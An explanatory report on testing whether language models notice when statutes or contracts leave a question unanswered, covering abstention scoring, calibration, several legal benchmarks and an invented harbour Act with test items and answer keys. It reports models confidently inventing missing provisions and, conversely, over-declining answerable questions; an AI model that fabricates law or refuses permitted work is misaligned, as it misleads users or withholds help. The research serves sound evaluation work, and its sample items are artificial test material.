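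CALRK-Bench deliberately leaves out controversial interpretations, and each of its questions has an answer in a Korean provision. It therefore tests whether a model notices a missing provision, but not whether it recognizes that the law gives no answer. The model also never has to say unprompted that something is missing, because the options include the missing provision. A synthetic version could drop the options and ask the retired employee's question directly. The model would then have to work out for itself that the answer depends on what counts as an estate claim.

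### Guessing a term that somebody has hidden

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman think that lawyers report gaps too readily. In *Generative Gap Filling*, they took real contracts, hid a clause, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked people and models to choose among four outcomes. The correct answer was the one that matched the hidden clause.

One contract was between a touring rapper and his booking agency. The rapper slipped, injured himself and cancelled, and the agency wanted its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. Across three such contracts, 465 laypeople chose the right outcome 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59% of the time. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. On a further 119 contracts,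 nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, the models averaged 87%.

Arbel and Hoffman conclude that "true gaps" are probably rare. Following earlier scholars, they distinguish three reasons a contract may omit something. The parties may have disagreed and left the matter out, they may have agreed and not bothered to write it down, or they may never have thought of it. They argue that only disagreement leaves a true gap, because the parties never had a shared intention to recover. In the other two cases, the rest of the contract is still evidence of what the parties wanted.

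Much of the models' success did not depend on reading that evidence. Given only the contract's title, they still scored 68%. Guessing would score 25%, so about 43 of the 63 points above chance were available without the contract's text. Removing the text did not lower accuracy for two of the three contracts. Accuracy fell almost to chance for the rapper's contract, but that contract contained another sentence saying that "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission," so the models were largely reading a term that was still in the contract.

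The unusual clauses are better evidence for Arbel and Hoffman. Where the hidden clause departed from the normal legal or commercial rule, the models were right about 60% of the time, while a model that only recited standard terms would have scored close to zero. Arbel and Hoffman treat the figure as suggestive because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual. The models can evidently infer something about an odd deal from its other terms, but they often made the same mistakes. All six failed on the same five contracts, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. If several models agree on what a missing term said, that may show only that they share an idea of what is normal.

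Critics of using models in this way, including James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, had argued that no experiment could show whether a model interprets correctly, because there is no accessible fact about legal meaning to check its interpretation against. Hiding a clause does provide a fact to check against, but that fact is what the parties wrote, and recovering it from the rest of the contract is prediction. Even predictions that are usually right do not replace hearing from the parties themselves.

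In contract law, predicting what the parties would have agreed has some relevance, because courts usually say that is what they look for when they fill a gap. Arbel and Hoffman propose treating a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest, with the model and the prompt disclosed. They don't suggest that the prediction should decide the case.

Their inference about how rare true gaps are is weaker. The parties had agreed on every hidden clause and written it down, so none could have been a true gap. The experiment shows that agreed terms are often predictable. Estimating how often the parties disagreed about a matter on which a litigated contract is silent would require studying those silences, and Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that the disputes that reach court may be less predictable.

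### Would it work for statutes?

Arbel and Hoffman tentatively suggest that hiding clauses could also help test statutory interpretation. A model might remember the hidden section of an old statute, as the GPBam results on German law suggest. A researcher could instead use an Act passed after the model's training ended, much as Arbel and Hoffman used recent contracts. The model might well predict correctly that the Act fines people who register a boat late.

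That would show that legislatures are predictable. Suppose a town's Act requires registration but sets no fine, and any model would guess a fine of 50 crowns. If Ana doesn't register, she owes nothing, even if the guess is a good one, because a fine exists only if the town enacts it. A legislature has to vote for its terms, whereas parties to a contract can be bound by terms they took for granted. The town may also have left the fine out deliberately, as part of a compromise of the kind Manning describes.

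Deletion is more useful for testing whether a model will admit that a provision isn't there. Take an invented Act with these two sections:

> Section 5. An owner who registers a boat late must pay a fine of 40 crowns.
>
> Section 6. The fine under section 5 doubles after 30 days.

Ana registers ten days late, and the question is what fine the Act requires.

| Version | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Both sections present | 40 crowns |
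| Section 5 removed, with a note that it is missing from this copy | A fine set by section 5, whose amount the copy does not show |
| Both sections removed and the rest renumbered, with a statement that this is the whole Act | The Act sets no fine |

In the second version, section 6 still shows that a fine exists and that Ana, at ten days, would not pay double. A careful reader can report only that much. A model that answers "40 crowns" or "50 crowns" has supplied an amount that the text does not state.

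For the third version, the test writer can then ask how large a fine the town would probably set if it added one. A guess is a good answer to this question. A model that gives a figure after reporting no fine has kept its prediction separate from its reading of the Act.

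## Scoring a model that may decline to answer

Suppose a test asks a model for the fine under each of 100 invented Acts, and the model can work out only 60 of them. If it declines to answer the other 40, its accuracy is 60%. If it instead picks one of four plausible amounts at random for each of the 40, it will get about ten right and its accuracy will be about 70%. Guessing therefore earns a higher score than declining, even though it produces about 30 wrong fines.

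### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. So declining never gives the best expected score, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit. A peer-reviewed version of the argument appeared in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

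The argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not how much of a model's actual guessing comes from this incentive. The evidence on how training affects abstention bears more directly on that question.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

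*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model is 90% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. On the 100 Acts, the model that declines when it doesn't know still scores 60, but the one that guesses now scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

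School examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the threshold, because a model can't adjust how cautiously it answers if the penalty is undisclosed. When *t* is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy.

The rule needs a change for questions that the law leaves open. If an Act sets no fine for late registration, "The Act sets no fine" is the correct answer and should earn 1 point. If the Act does set a fine and the model overlooked that section, the same answer should lose as many points as any other wrong answer. A model that says it can't tell should score 0. With *t* at 0.75, a model that is only 60% sure that the Act sets no fine should say that it is unsure.

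### Two error rates, and a third number

A single score can hide what kind of mistake a model makes. The wrong-commitment rate is the share of items with no determinate answer that the model answers anyway. The false-abstention rate is the share of items with a determinate answer that the model declines to answer. Here are four imaginary models on a test with 100 items of each kind.

| Model | Wrong-commitment rate | False-abstention rate |
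|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% |
| Never declines | 100% | 0% |
| Declines at random half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Usually reads correctly | 15% | 10% |

The model that always declines has a perfect first rate but is useless because it never answers a question. Never declining makes the second rate perfect, and the model's failure to decline when the text has no answer would not show up in a test that used only fully specified statutes. The third model's rates add up to 100%, as they do for any model that declines equally often whether or not the text has an answer.

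Neither rate includes ordinary mistakes. If the Act sets a fine of 40 crowns and a model answers 50, the model has not declined, and the item has an answer. A test therefore also has to report how often the model's definite answers are wrong.

### Confidence as a dial

Some models give a probability with each answer, so a user can decide how sure the model must be before relying on it. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers at a given threshold, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gives these results on ten questions:

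| Required confidence | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| None | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |

Plotting risk against coverage produces a risk-coverage curve. The better of two models has lower risk at the same coverage. Comparing models at equal coverage is fairer than comparing them at their usual rates of declining, since a model that often declines can look accurate because it answers only the easy questions.

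The curve depends only on how the model ranks its answers. If a model halved every probability it reported, the curve would stay the same, but under the penalty rule with *t* = 0.75 the model would never answer. The penalty rule requires the reported probabilities to be accurate, which is called calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain.

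Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and 0, so the average gap, known as the expected calibration error, is 0.10. With *t* at 0.75, the overconfidence lowers the model's score, because it will give all 100 of the answers it rates at 90% and score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 on them, when declining them would have scored 0.

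Good calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has no calibration error, but it doesn't help a lawyer decide which answers to check.

### When the right precedent is missing

The most detailed legal test of this kind, in Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), uses the 5,314 test passages of CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citing court attributed to it. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was correct. In 1,670 passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

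He tested six generative models, which write their answers, and four decision models. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each listed option instead of text. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
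| d1-ultra (decision) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

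The first two columns are the wrong-commitment and false-abstention rates. The generative models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the passages where none was right. Jev did so in only 30%, but it declined about a quarter of the questions it could have answered.

Jev's caution prevented fewer wrong answers than it seems. The accuracy figures imply that Jev chose a wrong holding in about 18% of all passages and Gemini in about 19%, counting both passages where the right holding was available and those where it wasn't. Jev made fewer of these errors than Gemini when the right holding was missing, but more when it was available. A lawyer using Jev would meet almost as many wrong citations as one using Gemini, and would have to look up about six times as many holdings that the tool should have found.

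The decision models were also no better than the best generative model at separating the two kinds of passage. When Demir adjusted pplx-decider's threshold so that it declined answerable questions as rarely as Gemini did, pplx-decider recognized 57.7% of the missing holdings, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. The decision models' advantages were their lower price (pplx-decider cost about 1/55 as much as Gemini) and a threshold that the user can choose.

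The first column can be misleading by itself, as a further experiment shows. The small open model Qwen3-8B picked a holding in 21.8% of the passages where none was right, a lower rate than any model in the table. But it also declined to answer 58.1% of the answerable passages, and Demir calls it unusable. After he trained it to imitate Jev's probabilities, it behaved almost exactly like Jev, and its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025.

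Most of the models tested were small, and the generative ones ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so larger models that reason for longer might do much better. Demir tested missing case authority, which is different from a statute that has no rule. Memory may also have helped, because the strongest models could pick the right holding about three times out of four from the case's citation alone. A model that remembers the real holding can notice that it isn't on the list without understanding the passage, which it couldn't do with an invented statute.

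### How bad is a wrong citation?

A wrong citation can end up in a court filing and lead to sanctions, while an unnecessary abstention costs a lawyer the time to look something up. Demir combines the two in a formula:

cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews,

where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is. Nobody has measured *k*, so he tries several values.

He also tests an agreement gate, which accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gives the same one and otherwise sends the question to a person. On the passages he set aside for this comparison, Gemini alone produced wrong citations in 18.4% of cases and unnecessary reviews in 3.0%. The gate reduced wrong citations to 9.4% but raised unnecessary reviews to 12.7%. The costs per 100 questions are below, with a column for a tool that declines everything.

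| *k* | Gemini alone | Gemini with the gate | Decline every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 | about 69 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 | about 69 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 | about 69 |

At *k* = 1 the formula equals one minus accuracy, and Gemini alone does slightly better than the gate. The gate does better once a wrong citation is about 8% worse than a review. At *k* = 5 the gate is clearly the best of the three options, and Gemini alone is already worse than having no tool.

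At *k* = 10 even the gate scores worse than declining everything, which has a penalty of 69 because about 69% of the passages contain the right holding. Demir found that the best policies at that value set a stricter threshold. Most of them sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less. If one bad citation does as much damage as ten wasted lookups, a lawyer should use the tool only for its highest-confidence answers.

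To connect this to the penalty rule, suppose declining always carries a penalty of one lookup and a wrong answer carries a penalty of *k* lookups. Answering is then worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) × *k* is less than 1, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/*k*. The threshold is 80% confidence for *k* = 5 and 90% for *k* = 10. Demir's own formula favours declining slightly more, because it applies no penalty for a review when the holding was missing.

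The harm from a model's errors also depends on the mix of questions. The right holding was missing in 31% of Demir's passages because he chose that share. If it is missing less often in real research, declining will waste more time, even if the model's two error rates stay the same.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that reason at length are worse at noticing that a question has no answer. They collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some with false premises, some about matters nobody knows, and some missing a crucial detail. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, they made questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence.

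When they should have abstained, two models trained to reason did so 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the detail the question lacked and gave a definite answer. Allowing more reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally made abstention worse.

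Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through the stages of its training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. Because that stage rewards correct answers, this result is some of the best evidence for Kalai and colleagues' explanation. It also supports the earlier worry about training models only on legal questions with definite answers. But the result comes from one model family, and the models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025.

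A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), found a similar pattern in seven reasoning models. They were much more likely than their ordinary versions to do well at answering but badly at abstaining. They also wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. The study reports that rewarding efficient reasoning reduces the problem, so poor abstention need not be a permanent effect of reasoning.

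Neither study used statutes, but the result would matter for legal advice. Lou and Shin cite research in which models filled in details missing from a prompt, without saying so, 41.1% of the time. If the training that raises scores on legal benchmarks also makes models more likely to fill gaps, people without lawyers could be worse off with a higher-scoring model.

### One response, three meanings

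Whether a model should decline to answer depends on what text it has been given. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Case Law* with South Korean fire-safety law, in which one provision often leaves a detail to another. For example, one decree requires builders to compare the area of a floor's openings with its "floor area", but another specifies how to measure floor area. The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that require both provisions, removed those answerable from the first alone, and kept 3,395.

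Each model answered when given no provisions, when given both, and when given only the first. When it was given only the first, the correct choice was always that the information was insufficient.

| Model | No provisions: right / wrong / declined | Both provisions: right / wrong / declined | First provision only: declined / answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6 / 18.5 / 14.9 | 85.2 / 1.3 / 13.4 | 72.1 / 27.9 |
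| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 / 26.5 / 13.0 | 86.1 / 9.5 / 4.5 | 54.4 / 45.6 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4 / 25.6 / 16.0 | 81.7 / 10.2 / 8.1 | 52.3 / 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 / 36.9 / 6.8 | 79.5 / 14.9 / 5.7 | 51.3 / 48.7 |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1 / 30.5 / 4.4 | 84.5 / 10.2 / 5.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 |

When a model is given no provisions, Chae and colleagues treat declining to answer as a sensible protection against making up law. When it is given both provisions, they count declining as a failure of reasoning, because the provisions contain the answer. When it is given only the first provision, declining is the only correct response.

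The paper describes GPT-4o as too conservative because it declined 13.4% of the questions when it had both provisions. Qwen3-32B is slightly more accurate, at 86.1% to GPT-4o's 85.2%. But under the penalty rule with *t* = 0.75, GPT-4o would score about 81 points per 100 questions and Qwen3-32B about 58, because GPT-4o rarely gave a wrong answer. When GPT-4o declined, it failed to find an available answer, but that is a much less serious failure than misstating a fire-safety rule.

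The last column is harder to interpret. A model that answered when given only the first provision may have invented the missing one, or it may have recalled it correctly. The models got 56% to 67% of the questions right with no provisions, so they could evidently recall some of the law. The prompt instructed them to rely only on the text, so it is fair to mark the answer wrong, but recalling real law is a different fault from inventing it.

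The same doubt applies to another finding in the study. Further training on legal documents made both Qwen models more accurate when given both provisions or neither, but worse at declining to answer when given only the first. Chae and colleagues see this as overconfidence. The same result would appear if the models had learned more Korean law and used it to answer. Repeating the test with invented statutes would distinguish the two explanations.

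### Teaching a model to prefer "insufficient"

Developers often train models using a reward model, a second model that scores replies so that training can favour the better ones. If the reward model scores a confident invention higher than an honest abstention, training will favour invention too. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces LegalRewardBench, a benchmark built to measure and correct this problem.

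The study used 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question had six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage that answers the question, and three left out both that passage and everything from the same part of the source. Four models answered every question from every set, and another model labelled the replies. Abstaining ranked above any attempt to answer when the answering passage was missing, and below any attempt when it was present. In the second case, better-supported attempts also ranked above less well-supported ones. These rankings produced 1,220 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.

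Training on these pairs hardly helped at first. The model Ministral-8B chose the preferred reply in 59.3% of test pairs before training and 61.9% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. Franzone and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the difference in length between abstentions, which are usually one sentence, and answers, which can run to several paragraphs.

The training method compares replies by the probability the model assigns to each whole text, which tends to shrink with every added word. Suppose an abstention has ten words, each with a probability of 0.5, and an answer has 100 words, each with a probability of 0.8. In base-2 logarithms, the abstention scores 10 × −1 = −10 and the answer scores 100 × −0.32 = −32. The abstention scores higher because it is shorter, even though each word of the answer is more probable. Averaging per word gives −1 for the abstention and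 −0.32 for the answer, so the answer scores higher.

The researchers used the average to test on LegalRewardBench. For training, they rewrote the abstentions and the rejected replies to be about as long as good answers, while keeping their faults. Ministral-8B then chose correctly in 81.8% of pairs, and in 84.9% when training also included general, non-legal pairs. The gain from adding general pairs is uncertain because it amounts to about five of the 156 test pairs, but the rise from 61.9% is far too large to dismiss.

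The model also improved on yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it had preferred "yes" almost every time. It became better at choosing between two replies, but Franzone and colleagues did not test whether it, or a model trained with its scores, would write better legal answers.

### Shortcuts a test has to block

Prompt length can distort a test as well as a training method. If a test writer makes a question unanswerable by deleting a section, the prompt gets shorter, and a model could learn to decline whenever the statute looks short. AbstentionBench's shortened mathematics questions have this weakness. Replacing the deleted section with an irrelevant one of similar length removes the clue. Franzone and colleagues did something similar by keeping every set at ten passages.

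Hedged answers are harder to score. Suppose the Act sets no fine, and a model replies, "Ana probably owes 50 crowns, but she should check with a lawyer." AbstentionBench's definition of abstention includes expressing uncertainty or caveats, so its grader could give the model credit. LegalRewardBench's labelling instructions treat a hedged answer as an attempt. The second approach is better for a legal test, because the reply gives Ana a figure that the Act doesn't contain.

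A model can also sound less committed without changing its conclusion. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) asked four models questions about Taiwanese law and told them they could leave out the exact article number if they were unsure. Three models then named an article only about 5% of the time, but their answers changed less than their citations did. In most replies, they still cited a vaguer authority, such as "under the Civil Code". A test should therefore ask for the conclusion separately and count any amount given there as a commitment, whatever caveats surround it.

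A grading model can introduce errors. AbstentionBench's grader matched human labels 88% of the time, so its errors could be as large as many of the differences between models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) usefully scores whether a model detected the missing condition separately from whether it abstained. But the prompt for its abstention grader includes the label for whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias how it grades a vague reply.

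*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to decline with a fixed "I don't know", which a program can detect exactly without a grader. It tests the model on 8,220 AbstentionBench questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable, so a model that always declined would wrongly decline the other 55.3%. However, the fixed phrase gives no reason for declining, and in law the right reply depends on whether a fact, a provision or a rule is missing.

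If an option such as "none of these" appears only when it is correct, a model can choose it without reading the statute. Demir offered it with every passage and made it the wrong answer for 69% of them. He also chose replacement holdings that resembled the ones he removed about as closely as CaseHOLD's ordinary wrong options do, so that an obvious misfit would not reveal the answer. A test writer could also vary the option's position and wording between items.

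An option to decline, even a well-hidden one, is a cue that there may be no right answer, so some items should have no answer options at all, as suggested for CALRK-Bench.

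## One invented statute altered to test each skill

A test writer can cover all these skills with one short Act by changing it a little at a time. The Act below is an illustration and does not come from an existing benchmark. It deals with boats left overnight on a harbour quay.

> Section 1. In this Act, "vessel" means anything built to carry people on water, whether or not it can still do so.
>
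> Section 2. A person who leaves a vessel on the quay overnight must have a permit for it.
>
> Section 3. The harbour office must give a permit to anyone who pays the fee.
>
> Section 4. The fee is 20 crowns per vessel per night.
>
> Section 5. A vessel longer than four metres must stand at the north end of the quay overnight.

The test writer also tells the model that this is the whole Act, that the town council passed every section on the same day, and that no other law applies. The Act has no penalties, so the rule of lenity does not apply.

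This version is fully specified for the questions below, but other questions could still be unclear, such as whether an air mattress is "built to carry people on water".

### Seven changes to the Act

Each row starts again from the clear Act.

| Facts and question | Clear Act | Change | Changed Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi drilled holes in an old rowing boat, filled it with soil and keeps it on the quay as a flower planter. Does he need a permit? | Yes | Delete section 1 | Not determined |
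| Ana leaves her canoe overnight in an alcove in the quay wall, where it is in nobody's way. Does she need a permit? | Yes | Add "Section 6. The purpose of this Act is to keep the quay clear for fire engines at night." | Not determined |
| Ana leaves the spare anchor from her sailing boat on the quay overnight. Does she need a permit? | No | Add "Section 6. Section 2 also applies to nets, crab pots, fishing lines and other gear." | Not determined |
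| Ana leaves a five-metre motorboat on the quay overnight. At which end must it stand? | North | Add "Section 6. A vessel with an engine must stand at the south end of the quay overnight." | Not determined |
| The same motorboat | North | Add the same section 6, and "Section 7. If two sections conflict, the one with the higher number prevails." | South |
| Ana wants a permit for one canoe for two nights. How much must she pay? | 40 crowns | Delete section 4 | Not determined |
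| The same permit | 40 crowns | Delete section 4, and add "Section 6. If this Act sets no amount for a payment, nothing is owed." | Nothing |

Section 1 makes the planter a vessel because of what it was built for. Without that definition, the planter raises the same doubt as Ravi's houseboat, and it is a vessel only if the meaning of "vessel" depends on what a thing was built for. A sound rowing boat needs a permit with or without section 1, and a wheelbarrow never does, so both are good controls.

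The canoe in the alcove still falls within the words of section 2, but it could not block a fire engine. As with her boat at the pier, whether that excuses Ana depends on the method of interpretation, which the prompt does not specify. As a control, the writer can replace the purpose with "to raise money for repairs to the quay". Ana's fee would serve that purpose, so she needs a permit whether the interpreter follows the words or the purpose.

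Nets, crab pots and fishing lines are all fishing equipment, but they are also all things people take to sea. The anchor belongs only to the wider class, so it needs a permit only under the wider reading. A fishing rod needs a permit under both readings, and a sofa needs one under neither.

The two sections about where a boat must stand conflict for Ana's motorboat, and neither is more specific than the other, because some long boats have no engine and some short boats have one. Ana could avoid the conflict by taking the boat home, so the question has to ask where the boat must stand while it is on the quay. A reply that mentions taking it home should not lose marks.

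Without section 4, section 3 still requires applicants to pay a fee to get a permit, but no section sets the amount. Answering "40 crowns" or "nothing" would mean inventing a figure, though adding the closure rule makes "nothing" correct.

### Earlier tests that edit one rule at a time

In mutation testing, programmers check their tests by putting a small bug in a program and seeing whether a test fails. Padhye (2024), in *Software Engineering Methods For AI-Driven Deductive Legal Reasoning*, applied this method to the US tax code. He struck one clause from a rule about extra deductions for older spouses, then asked Claude 3 Opus to invent a case that the two versions would treat differently. It described a couple who file separately, one of whom is over 65 and has his own income. The shortened rule would allow a deduction for him, but the original would not. A writer should find such a case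 for every change to the harbour Act, since a change that affects no answer can only serve as a control.

In *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test on environmental penalties, GPT-5.5 rewrites the provision behind a real case, and the answer key gives the right conclusion under each version. If the edit is irrelevant to the case, the conclusion should stay the same. Han and colleagues found that models predicting court judgments were reliable when a revision should not change the result, but struggled when it should. A model that ignored revisions would produce the same pattern, so a test needs both kinds of edit.

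These edits replace one definite answer with another. Deleting the fee is closer to what *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) did with arithmetic word problems. Each problem is a tree in which some quantities depend on others, and removing a condition needed to reach the answer makes the problem unanswerable. Every unanswerable problem has an answerable counterpart. In the conditions where each model did worst, GPT-4o made up answers to 61% of the unanswerable problems and o3-mini to 42%. Both models are old now, but the method applies directly to the statute, because Ana's total depends on the number of nights and the nightly fee, and deleting section 4 removes the fee.

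### What a reply has to contain

A reply of "unclear" can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a model might decline to say where the motorboat must stand because it thinks "engine" is vague, without noticing the conflict. The writer therefore asks for four things:

- a conclusion, which is either an answer or "not determined"
- the kind of indeterminacy, if there is any: a missing fact, a missing provision, unclear wording, a purpose that diverges from the text, a conflict, or silence
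- the provisions the model relied on
- what would settle the question

A good reply about Ravi's planter would be:

> The statute does not determine the conclusion because the wording of section 2 is unclear. A definition of "vessel" would settle it, as would a binding decision on whether the word depends on what a thing was built for or on what it can do now.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a similar format for models that judge whether an AI system's response breaks a set of rules. The judging model answers yes, no or "unsure" for every rule, lists the rules that other rules override, and then gives a final verdict. An answer of "unsure" does not show what the model is unsure about, so the harbour format also requires an answer to name the kind of indeterminacy.

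Asking for the provisions matters even when the conclusion is definite. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models apply rules from policies, contracts, regulations and basketball transactions. In one example, two replies correctly reject a claim. One relies on a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver, while the other notices the waiver and rejects the claim because it was not covered. Depending on the model, between 25% and 77% of the answers with the correct conclusion left out a required ground or got one wrong. The true figures are probably lower, because the automatic check rejected about a fifth of the replies that human reviewers considered complete.

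A program can grade the first three parts of a reply. For the fourth, the key can list the possible readings and accept anything that would leave only readings that give the same result. Dovier and colleagues' program for Italian criminal law works this way, drawing a conclusion only if it holds under every remaining reading. For instance, a photograph showing a gap between a victim's handbag and her waist would rule out some degrees of attachment between them. A new definition of "vessel" would also narrow the readings of the harbour Act.

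### Two models that look the same on the clear Act

Here are invented results for two models, with 50 items for each version. One harbour Act cannot supply that many items, so the writer would need similar Acts on other subjects.

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Act | 96% | 96% |
| Definition deleted | 30% | 82% |
| Purpose clause added | 44% | 76% |
| "Other gear" added | 38% | 70% |
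| Conflict without a priority rule | 24% | 90% |
| Conflict with a priority rule | 94% | 52% |
| Fee deleted | 18% | 86% |
| Fee deleted, closure rule added | 90% | 40% |

Model A applies the rules it finds, including priority and closure rules, but usually makes up an answer when no rule settles the question. Model B detects conflicts and gaps but often misses the section that resolves them. With 50 items, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

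Model B averages 71% over the seven changed versions, against 48% for Model A. But a model that always replied "not determined" would also score 71%, because that is the right answer in five of the seven. The test writer has to add enough controls with definite answers, such as the sound rowing boat and the fishing rod, to make that strategy score poorly.

Real models show similar differences. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado and withheld a critical fact from 56% of them. When the facts were complete, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% right and GPT-5.2 got 85%. When a fact was missing, Sonnet deferred its decision only 8% of the time and GPT-5.2 30%. With an instruction to defer when critical information was missing, GPT-5.2 did so in 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on the complete ones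 fell to 68%.

Models can also be too cautious without such instructions. Kazemi and colleagues report that six models answered "unknown" to between 40% and 82% of the BoardgameQA puzzles in their harder benchmark, although "unknown" was right for only a third of them.

The response format may change the result. Afane and colleagues had Sonnet list the legal requirements, check each against the facts, and review the check before deciding. Sonnet then got 89% right on both complete and incomplete cases. A format that asks for provisions and kinds of indeterminacy could help a model in the same way, so the writer should ask for a free-form reply on half of the items. Otherwise the test may measure what a model can do with a checklist, which most people who ask about a permit will not supply.

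### Checking the key with lawyers

Answer keys contain mistakes even when a program computes them. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests in which models apply written rules to cases. The program for one tax test left out an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers. The scorer for LegalBench's version of the SARA tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. After Xiao and Cai corrected the scorer, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

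Some answer keys also contained definite answers that the prompt did not support. In one SARA question, the statute excerpt left out the tax rates needed for the answer. In another test, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels in the key. A program can catch such contradictions, but a reader has to notice that the tax rates are missing or that "vessel" is less vague than the writer thought.

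At least six lawyers who did not help write the harbour Act should answer every case. They should see exactly what the model sees and answer in the same format, without knowing the intended answers. Each lawyer should see only one version of a case, since anyone who saw the planter with and without section 1 would know what the writer was testing. They should also say whether a competent colleague could defend a different answer, because people's judgments about whether a text is ambiguous can follow their policy preferences.

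The lawyers may support a label of "not determined" without using those words. Suppose three of them firmly say that Ravi needs a permit and three firmly say he doesn't. The disagreement measure from Dong and colleagues can distinguish this from six lawyers who cannot decide. If a lawyer's *x* is 1 for a firm "required", 0 for a firm "not required" and 0.5 for no decision, the total disagreement splits into two parts:

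4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4*s*²,

where *x̄* is the lawyers' average and *s*² is the variance of their answers. The average on the right measures indecision within each lawyer, and 4*s*² measures disagreement between them. Three firm answers each way give 0 + 1, while six undecided lawyers give 1 + 0. For unclear wording, the writer should expect mostly disagreement between lawyers. If every lawyer is undecided, the Act may be silent on the question, or the facts may be unclear.

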